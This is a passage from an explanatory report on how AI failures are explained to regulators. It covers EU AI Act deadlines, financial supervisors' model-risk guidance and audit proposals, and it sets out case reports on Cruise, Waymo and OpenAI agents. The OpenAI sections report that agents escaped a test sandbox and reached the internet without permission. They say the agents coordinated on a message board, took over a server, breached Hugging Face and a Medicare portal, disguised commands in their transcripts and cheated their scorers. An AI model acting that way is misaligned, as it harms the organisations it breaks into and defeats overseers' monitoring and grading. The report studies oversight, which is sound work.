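| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act's 2024 text also requires adversarial testing and incident reports for models that pose systemic risks. If a lender builds a credit tool on a language model, the model's provider already has duties, but those for the credit tool start in December 2027.

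Incident reporting and the right to an explanation are not in the postponed sections, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. Both will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. As Legal 500 explains, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities follow a separate rule. This could discourage thorough repairs, because redesigning an old lending model could bring it under every duty in the table, while deleting one input may leave it outside the Act.

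Firms also lack an official standard for what counts as a sufficient explanation. A system that conforms to a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard so far, on quality management. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points providers to a code of practice, which does not give them the same presumption.

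Three smaller changes affect audits directly. The European Union extended to all providers and deployers the permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lender needs such data to compare approval rates between groups, so this removes one legal obstacle to finding faults like the one the Finnish authorities found. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers no longer have to follow a common template for their monitoring plans, and that firms with up to 749 employees may qualify for simplified technical documentation. These last two changes save firms work but may make it harder for an authority to compare documents from different firms.

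### What financial supervisors will accept

Financial supervisors had rules about understanding models long before the AI Act. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model-risk guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Few of the documents mention explainability, but most implicitly require it. Directors must understand a model well enough to challenge it, developers must document its logic and limits, and independent validators must judge whether it is conceptually sound.

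The guidance also calls for firms to apply stricter controls to riskier models. A model that nobody can explain is likely to count as risky, so the demands for understanding are strictest for the models that are hardest to explain.

National guidance differs on models that firms buy from vendors. The US guidance of 2011 let a bank rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when it lacked full information, and Japan's accepts validation based on the best information available. But the United Arab Emirates' central bank says a firm must treat a model it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose.

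Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't expect explanation techniques to solve the problem. Besides the instability described earlier, they warn that an explanation may misrepresent the model's decision, fail to hold for a wider population, or mislead while looking plausible. They still suggest that supervisors could require several techniques for a complex model, because one is unlikely to be enough. Agreement between techniques would offer some reassurance, though it wouldn't prove that any of them was right.

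Their main proposal, described earlier, amounts to a waiver for a model that falls somewhat short on explainability but clearly outperforms simpler ones, if the firm adds safeguards such as stability tests. The developer might first have to compare the model with simpler challenger models in a range of scenarios. When a bank uses such a model to calculate its required capital, the supervisor could also set a stricter floor on the result than international rules now provide for.

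The proposal is sensible, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the supervisor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't give a measure of how large a shortfall is acceptable, and they accept that explainability is a matter of degree. They also cite doubts in a Canadian report about whether complex models always predict better. If that report is right, comparing them with simpler models could make many waivers unnecessary.

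Insurance supervisors put more emphasis on who will read the explanation. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors advises insurers to give auditors and supervisors fuller technical information than policyholders. Its example for policyholders is a premium influenced 40% by driving history, 30% by vehicle type and 20% by location. This is easy to read, but a supervisor would also need to know what accounts for the remaining 10% and which baseline the insurer chose, since percentages of this kind depend on the baseline. The association suggests that insurers consider a simpler model where the risk is high and the explanation tools are weak.

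The rules for banks are still changing. Canada's banking supervisor published its final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. US regulators revised their guidance in 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving" (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Other law, including fair-lending law, still applies to a US bank that uses a language model to help decide on loans, but the main guidance on model risk doesn't cover what explanation the bank's examiners should expect.

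Aviation guidance is more explicit about who needs an explanation after something goes wrong. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the explanations that pilots and other users need during operation from those that engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need before or after it. EASA also expects developers to include a way to record the data that investigators will use. Similarly, a credit supervisor reviewing a wrongful refusal a year later needs the applicant's inputs, the model version and the output from the day of the decision.

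### Dutch banks and their supervisors

Interviews can show what firms think supervisors want, which written guidance doesn't. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities about consumer credit, credit-risk models and money-laundering detection. They showed both groups a list of ten types of information and asked which were relevant to a supervisor.

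The supervisors chose all ten for every use. The banks gave five sets of answers: two for consumer credit, two for money laundering and one for credit risk.

| Type of information | Bank answers that called it relevant, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Rules and guidelines behind the design | 5 |
| Process of designing and testing the system | 5 |
| Data and features behind an outcome | 4 |
| Training and test data | 4 |
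| Training of the people who explain the system | 4 |
| People accountable for the system | 4 |
| Performance and accuracy | 3 |
| How the bank handles feedback | 3 |
| Reasons for a particular outcome | 2 |
| People involved in developing the system | 1, and 1 in part |

The low figure for reasons is surprising because most explanation methods exist to provide reasons. Three of the five answers treated the cause of an individual outcome as unnecessary for a supervisor.

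Kuiper and colleagues conclude that supervisors take a broader view of explainability than banks do. Banks tend to think of the model and how its inputs lead to outputs, while supervisors also want to know about the organisation around it, such as who is responsible for data quality. The answers fit this pattern overall, but the banks also disagreed with one another. One set of answers matched the supervisors' list exactly and another nearly did, while one included only four items. Supervisors also lose nothing by calling everything relevant in an interview, so the documents they open during a real examination would be a better test of what they need.

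The details of the three uses explain some of the differences. In consumer credit, fixed lending standards already limit how much a person may borrow, so those standards explain most refusals whatever the AI model recommends. One bank gave its mortgage staff a traffic-light rating but withheld the model's details so that they could not game it. The bank would presumably have to tell a financial supervisor more.

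For detecting money laundering, the supervisor allowed any type of model that the bank could explain properly, and decided case by case whether the explanation was sufficient. One bank used SHAP to show its investigators the most influential inputs for each suspicious transaction. Another reported that its machine-learning models produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer suspicious transactions than its old rules.

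Without a fixed standard, banks hesitated to develop complex models because they didn't know what supervisors would approve, while supervisors were waiting to see real models before saying what they would allow. Participants proposed more contact between the two during development. That would probably help, though a supervisor who has advised on a model may be more reluctant to reject it later.

### Practitioners who treat explanation as a condition of approval

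In more recent interviews for *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) found similar uncertainty outside the Netherlands. Between April and November 2025, they asked 20 people who work with AI in finance, including executives, developers and regulators, to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. They used the rankings to start a conversation about priorities and did not analyse them statistically.

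Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions. Several said they took compliance for granted because it was so basic, and some of them ranked it low. A consultant who certifies AI systems said of financial services that "you would just not get the approval if there [were] no explainability". Another participant said explanations were mostly for the regulator. An explanation written mainly to get approval may satisfy a checklist without helping the firm's own staff find faults.

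Colleagues can be a harder audience than the regulator. One participant showed SHAP plots to a bank's business team, who did not understand them because they were used to regression coefficients. The participant then wrote descriptions by hand, saying whether each input's effect was rising, falling or more complex. Others used language models to turn SHAP values into sentences, which someone then had to check in case the models had introduced errors.

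Some firms may also believe the rules are stricter than they are. Two participants said European authorities do not allow black-box models in decision-making. But the Dutch supervisors had said they did not in principle restrict particular types of AI, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate regulatory capital. The participants may have been describing how supervisors apply the rules in practice, since a firm may see little difference between a banned model and a legal one that takes years to approve.

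By contrast, a participant from a less strictly regulated market said the regime was "still weak" and that questions about how the model worked rarely came up. A firm that is rarely asked has less reason to prepare an answer. The sample is small and mostly European, so it can't show how common either experience is.

### Telling developers to write better explanations

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested whether authorities could improve explanations by describing more clearly what they want. The participants were 124 graduate students on a US software course, most of whom had some professional, internship or research experience in data science. They spent about eight hours designing explanations for a device that checks eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Each student wrote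 general information about the device and an explanation of an individual result.

The researchers randomly gave each student one of six versions of a policy. Half of the versions were a one-sentence request for clear and accessible explanations. The other half added a list of requirements, such as describing limitations, stating which personal data the device used and writing at an eighth-grade reading level. The stated purpose was either human–AI collaboration or the dignity of individuals, and some versions stated no purpose.

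Neither the detail nor the purpose made much difference. Students tended to include what developers know well, such as accuracy figures, even when their version did not require them. They rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version required it. Many claimed in a self-assessment that they had complied when they obviously had not, so authorities that rely on a firm's own declaration should be cautious.

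In a second experiment, 70 students in the next run of the course received the detailed policy and lost marks if they ignored it. Compliance rose on most requirements, but only 20% reported the personal data used, and 47% gave a workable way to report misuse or harm.

The explanations themselves improved much less. Nahar and colleagues judged that 86% of the individual explanations in the second experiment required knowledge of machine learning, compared with 88% in the first. One student printed a row of numerical SHAP values for the pixels along the top edge of the photograph. A rare good explanation included what the scan showed, a warning that the condition could cause blindness, and advice to see an eye specialist urgently.

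Students who had to write about harms and how to report them were more likely to place the model in a clinical setting, at least in the general information. Requiring developers to think about how a model will be used may achieve more than demanding clarity. One student complained that "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation", which suggests that a firm may need someone other than its engineers to write the explanation.

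The experiment is limited because the researchers judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on nurses or patients. They randomly assigned only the six policy versions, and the second experiment also told students whom to write for, so marking may not account for all of the change. Only four individual explanations met the reading-level requirement, but the formula penalises long words, and "retinopathy" is hard to avoid. The researchers also judged quality only for explanations meant for nurses or patients, and a regulator would want more technical detail than a patient. The result still casts doubt on whether a clearly written rule will produce a clear explanation.

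### Audit reports and audits of understanding

An authority can also ask independent auditors to examine the firm. Their report is useful only if the reader knows how they worked. A finding of no bias, for example, means much less if the firm chose the test cases and the auditors could only submit queries. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer, Mick Yang and colleagues therefore propose that auditors state who they are, what they examined and how, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result.

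The most ambitious proposals concern companies that build the most capable (frontier) models. Bodkin and colleagues describe a scheme by Miles Brundage and others with four levels of assurance, from limited to very high. From the second level up, auditors would have deep access for months, including interviews with staff. A regulator can use the level to judge how much an audit could have found, which isn't possible with a simple pass.

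Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to also examine how well developers understand their own work. They worry that, because AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, the people who approve it may no longer know what it does. In a *comprehension audit*, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as a new training method, and study it before they notify the team. The team then answers questions in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without using AI to form the answers. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect.

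The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline and a named manager, and the auditors return to check that the team has filled the gap. After a failure, the company has to pause all releases of systems that depend on the work, including internal releases. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything and be forced to roll back earlier releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. A team that postpones the meeting beyond the deadline faces the same restrictions until it holds the meeting.

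Auditors would check only a sample. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance is 58%, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60% of failures, 17 audits at the 25% failure rate have a 94% chance of catching at least one. So the method should detect a widespread loss of understanding fairly well, but it could easily miss an isolated one.

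Nobody appears to have tried comprehension audits yet. They address a weakness in AI oversight, because a manager who can't explain a change will struggle to judge whether it is safe. But the proposal doesn't expect developers to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands, so a team could pass by explaining its code and experiments without knowing why the model flatters its users. Understanding also doesn't guarantee good judgement, as the British credit trial showed. Comprehension audits would therefore have to accompany tests of the model.

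### Explanation or outcome testing

Supervisors have to decide how much to rely on a firm's explanation of its model and how much on tests of what the model does. The first argument for explanations is accountability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't expect supervisors to trust results they can't understand, and cite the Swiss supervisor's concern that nobody can critically assess such results. Explanations can also be available before harm occurs, whereas loan defaults may take years to appear and a capital model may fail only in a recession that isn't in the data.

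Singapore's financial supervisor, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite, notes that newer uses of generative AI may have no readily available right answers to test against. A bank can count how many borrowers defaulted, but it can't as easily score a summary of a customer's complaint. A model can also test well while relying on a bad rule, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia model.

The case for outcome testing is that explanations are weak evidence for officials. The firm usually produces them, no accepted measure shows whether they are correct, and the experiments described earlier give little sign that they reliably help people notice a flawed model. An authority can repeat a test without trusting the firm's account. It can establish that a model still refuses people from one district without knowing which internal feature causes the refusals.

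Some rules let a provider comply without explaining how its model generates an output. From 2 December 2026, the EU will prohibit AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. For a system not designed for that purpose, the EU will ask whether such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, and whether the provider has reasonable safeguards that demonstrably prevent them or make them sufficiently unlikely.

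Under the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, tests compensate for a missing explanation. That seems to be the wrong priority for judging a repair. A supervisor needs the outcome test even when the explanation is excellent, because a firm can describe a fault perfectly and still fail to remove it. The explanation is more useful for choosing what to test and for deciding how far to trust a good result in conditions the test did not cover.

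Supervisors interviewed by Kuiper and colleagues said that a Dutch bank has to run a new credit-risk model in the background for at least three years before it can win approval. This gives the supervisor a record that doesn't depend on anyone's explanation. But it could also delay the use of a better model, or a repaired one if it counts as new, while the bank keeps using the old one.

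## Case reports: AI failures explained to authorities

When an AI system fails in public, officials have to act quickly on whatever the company tells them, because they can't wait three years for a record of its results. Records of four cases from 2023 to 2026 show what officials heard, how quickly they heard it and what happened to the repair. Two involve driverless cars, and two involve AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

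### What a recall report contains

A company that recalls a vehicle in the United States files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. On the standard form, the company describes the defect, its cause, why it is dangerous and how many vehicles have it. The company also gives a dated history, the remedy, and how the new part differs from the old one. The form therefore covers the cause, the extent and the change made, which are three elements of a remediation statement. It has no heading for a before-and-after test or for the risk that remains after the repair.

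### Cruise and the video

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then moved forward and dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

Cruise had good evidence within hours. That night its staff and contractors took over 100 photos and videos, and one of them reported blood and skin on the ground, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded, in findings Cruise later published, that the company's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. More than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials that day, knew before the meetings with NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the mayor's office.

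The officials learned much less. In early messages, Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Staff meant to play the full video at the meetings, but connection problems prevented this in some cases (Fortune, 2024). Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise sent regulators the video over the following weeks.

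The DMV gives a different account, which Luu summarises in notes on the law firm's report. According to the DMV, Cruise played only part of the video, and the department learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October.

Even when a video shows an event accurately, the viewer still has to find the part that matters, much as a clinician looking at a heatmap has to work out why the collarbones are bright. An official who expected an ordinary collision could miss the car's second movement, especially over a poor connection. One spoken sentence would have made it hard to miss. The larger problem was that Cruise knew the most important fact about the accident and left it out of its first messages.

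Quinn Emanuel's evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The law firm blamed a "basic misunderstanding of what regulatory authorities need to know". That conclusion deserves some caution because, as Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

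According to Smart Cities Dive, the 195-page report recommends changes to crisis response and regulatory compliance, and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations. Better crisis response would help officials after the next accident, but preventing a car from moving off with someone underneath requires a separate repair and test.

### Waymo and the school buses

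In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is easy to follow. The software has a feature that keeps the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release on 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, and moved the car to clear the way.

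A school official can understand this explanation and can see what the repaired car should do, which is to stay where it is until the bus has finished. (The box for the cause is blank in the published report. Waymo put the cause under the description of the defect.)

The report also gives a clear history. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. The report reached NHTSA on 10 December, more than three weeks after the update was finished, so it described a completed repair rather than a proposed one. Waymo was probably right not to wait, since children were getting on and off these buses. But on testing, Waymo wrote only that the update followed "successful validation", and did not describe the test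 or its results.

NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October, after a media report of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The school district in Austin, Texas, then sent the regulator a letter listing 19 incidents. Five occurred after 5 November, when Waymo had written to reassure the district about its software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

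That can't explain what happened in January 2026, when every affected car had the new software. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January. A district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the update and the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by then, up from the "at least 6" reported in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*.

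So the violations continued, but it is less clear whether the same fault caused them. The update may have failed in some situations, or it may have removed the fault that Waymo described while something else in the software led to the same result, as the bank branch replaced the postcode in the credit example. There may have been a second cause, because Austin had recorded 20 citations by 1 December and Waymo's report links only 12 to the defect, leaving at least eight unexplained.

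To judge whether the update worked, NHTSA would need to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after it, and in what share of those encounters they drove on. The recall report has neither figure. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that NHTSA asked Waymo to provide more details by 20 January. In the same article, Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how the cars behave around school buses.

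Waymo is more candid about an unfinished repair in a later filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall concerns cars that, on faster roads, may slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo calls its repair to these cars an "interim remedy", so the regulator can expect another one.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July, connected it to the breach the next day, informed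 Hugging Face and went public on 21 July.

OpenAI acted quickly once it had made the connection, but its staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server in May, and these grew into a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed this and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents in the ExploitGym test who were using the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests two days later.

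The staff who investigated in June knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as missed warnings. They were also failures to explain the problem inside the company, because the people who could have stopped the tests did not know what the alerts meant.

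#### The records behind the two accounts

OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of earlier runs. It found that cheating had increased over the course of the training that contributed to the incident, and that the training had rewarded some of this cheating. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. The ExploitGym test also contained tasks that may be impossible. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

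The second account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

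Having both kinds of record was useful because a model's stated reasoning can leave out what drove its behaviour. METR could trace a message to the agent that wrote it, then compare the agent's reasoning with what it did. However, most transcripts were missing a little activity, and in about 7% of transcripts agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. These disguises were small trials and easy to spot. METR found no sign of more serious tampering but could not rule it out.

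The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The agent that summarised this for METR did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second agent, asked to check the summary, suggested that it may have overstated the problem. An authority that uses AI to read an incident's logs could receive an account that similarly understates what happened.

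#### Where the accounts differ

The largest disagreement is about the agents' motive. OpenAI concludes that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Fortune (2026) gives a similar explanation and quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked.

METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks. They did not submit those answers because they mistakenly assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained improperly, a problem that stealing more answers would not have solved.

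The difference affects the remedy. If agents tend to look for answers, a company can block access to the answers. If they tend to look for ways to fool the scorer, the company also has to remove impossible tasks or let agents report them and still receive credit.

The accounts also seem to disagree about the logs. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate records affected the logs its graders and monitors see, whereas METR counts the disguised commands as successful. The two accounts may be describing different records. A regulator would need to know which logs the agents could not tamper with before relying on either account.

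OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events. That seems too reassuring. In its own review, OpenAI found that agents had improvised message boards during training, and that they probed systems outside their task more often as one of the training runs went on.

#### Measures, and questions from the Senate

OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the main model by 25 July. It is restricting network access. It is also extending automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning and actions, aiming to cover all work in which models use tools. Staff who receive an alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might have changed the decision of 27 June.

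According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for. METR did not check the claim. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards, the planned remedies and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should cover whether the planned measures address the root causes, and could take weeks or months.

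US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation with a letter to OpenAI on 9 September. He asked 16 questions, set a deadline of 1 October and called the decision to continue testing "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He took the scale of the attack from METR's report, but METR had not examined when OpenAI knew about the agents' behaviour, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes. OpenAI's own report supports his criticism better, since it describes the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July.

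Hawley also objected that OpenAI had redacted details and that the investigators could not question the main model. METR states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The second objection is harder to resolve because OpenAI had cut off access to the model as a safety measure, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This prevented experiments that might have shown why the model behaved as it did.

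Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the risks of its models. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to him and another senator by pointing to a published report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The review after the Hugging Face attack uncovered an earlier incident. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and texts that show how slowly news of the breach spread. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline.

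| Date (2026) | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email in a daily check of a public inbox | Almost 36 hours |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 4 days |
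| 19 September | Prime Minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of it | 4 days |

The email explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. An official with no technical training could understand most of the email, but it went to an address for security tips from the public.

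Some of the detail was lost as the news moved up through government. A ministerial briefing of 18 September called the incident "low impact" and reported no sign that the agent had read, changed or removed "data", patient records, personal details, passwords or other credentials. A minister could take this to mean that the agent had accessed no data at all, although OpenAI's email had already described the internal files the agent read.

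The public explanation was simpler still. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the Deputy Prime Minister said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence", and the Prime Minister said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". These phrases correctly convey that the agent got round a refusal, but not whether the weakness lay in the portal, the agent or both, which anyone deciding on a remedy has to know.

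The government's remedies dealt with the portal. Services Australia took it offline and formed a team to correct its code, and the minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. The agency also confirmed the weakness with specialist testers and searched the logs for activity that OpenAI had not mentioned. These checks were useful for verifying OpenAI's account, but they did not test whether OpenAI had made its agents safer.

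OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff saw the incident as a technical matter and so wrote to technical staff.

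Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now informs affected organisations immediately and is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI had notified New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. The notification is evidence of faster notice, but the hack suggests that the new precautions had not stopped agents from entering systems without permission.

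The government set up a task force, began a forensic investigation and considered whether the agent's actions had broken Australian law. It is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome such a requirement. By late November, the affair had strengthened the case for the AI safety legislation that the government hopes to introduce in 2027.

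### Poor explanation, or late and partial disclosure

| | Cruise | Waymo | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | Next day, without the dragging | Recall report, 79 days after the first known case | To Hugging Face, a day after the alert | Email, 83 days after the breach |
| Form | Meetings and a video | Standard form | Technical report, then an outside investigation | Short email |
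| Main weakness | Disclosure | No test results | Missed warnings, imperfect records | Delay |
| Official response | DMV suspended the licence; federal investigations | Investigations by NHTSA and the NTSB | Questions from two senators | Task force and parliamentary hearing |
| Check on the remedy | None in the law firm's findings | Violations continued | Outside METR's scope | Portal offline; no outside test of the agents |

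Better explanation methods can help with only some of these problems. When a company knowingly leaves out a fact, the remedy is a duty to disclose it. When a clear email goes unread, the remedy is a deadline and a named recipient. When agents can alter their own transcripts, the company has to keep logs that the agents can't reach.

The explanations themselves were mixed in quality. Waymo explained the cause well but gave NHTSA little basis for judging the repair. OpenAI and METR had detailed records, including the agents' own reasoning, and still drew different conclusions about motive. In Australia, a reasonable explanation became less precise each time somebody summarised it.

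The strongest protective steps required hardly any understanding of the AI. The DMV could suspend a licence without knowing why the car had moved, and Services Australia could switch off a portal without knowing why the agent had attacked it. Understanding matters more when an authority has to decide whether to let the system back into service.

Comparing Cruise and Waymo does not establish that candour leads to better treatment by regulators. Cruise gave officials a partial account and lost its licence, whereas Waymo filed a clear report and kept operating. But the Cruise car had severely injured a woman, while Waymo reported no collisions, and there is no case of a company that had the same accident as Cruise and told officials everything. The DMV might have suspended Cruise even after a perfect explanation, and NHTSA might have treated Waymo no differently after a poor one.

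These four cases are also a biased sample. They became public because they went badly enough to attract investigators, journalists or politicians. When a company explains a fault well and an official approves the repair, there may be no hearing and no released emails. A collection of famous failures will therefore contain too few successful explanations, and can't show how often a good one works.

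A regulator could learn more from an experiment in which it randomly assigns its examiners one of two reports of the same incident. One report would only describe what happened, and the other would also give the cause, the test results and the remaining risk. The regulator could then compare what the two groups ask for and order. The experiment would measure judgement on paper and would miss the delays that did so much damage in Australia, but it would have the comparison group that these cases lack.
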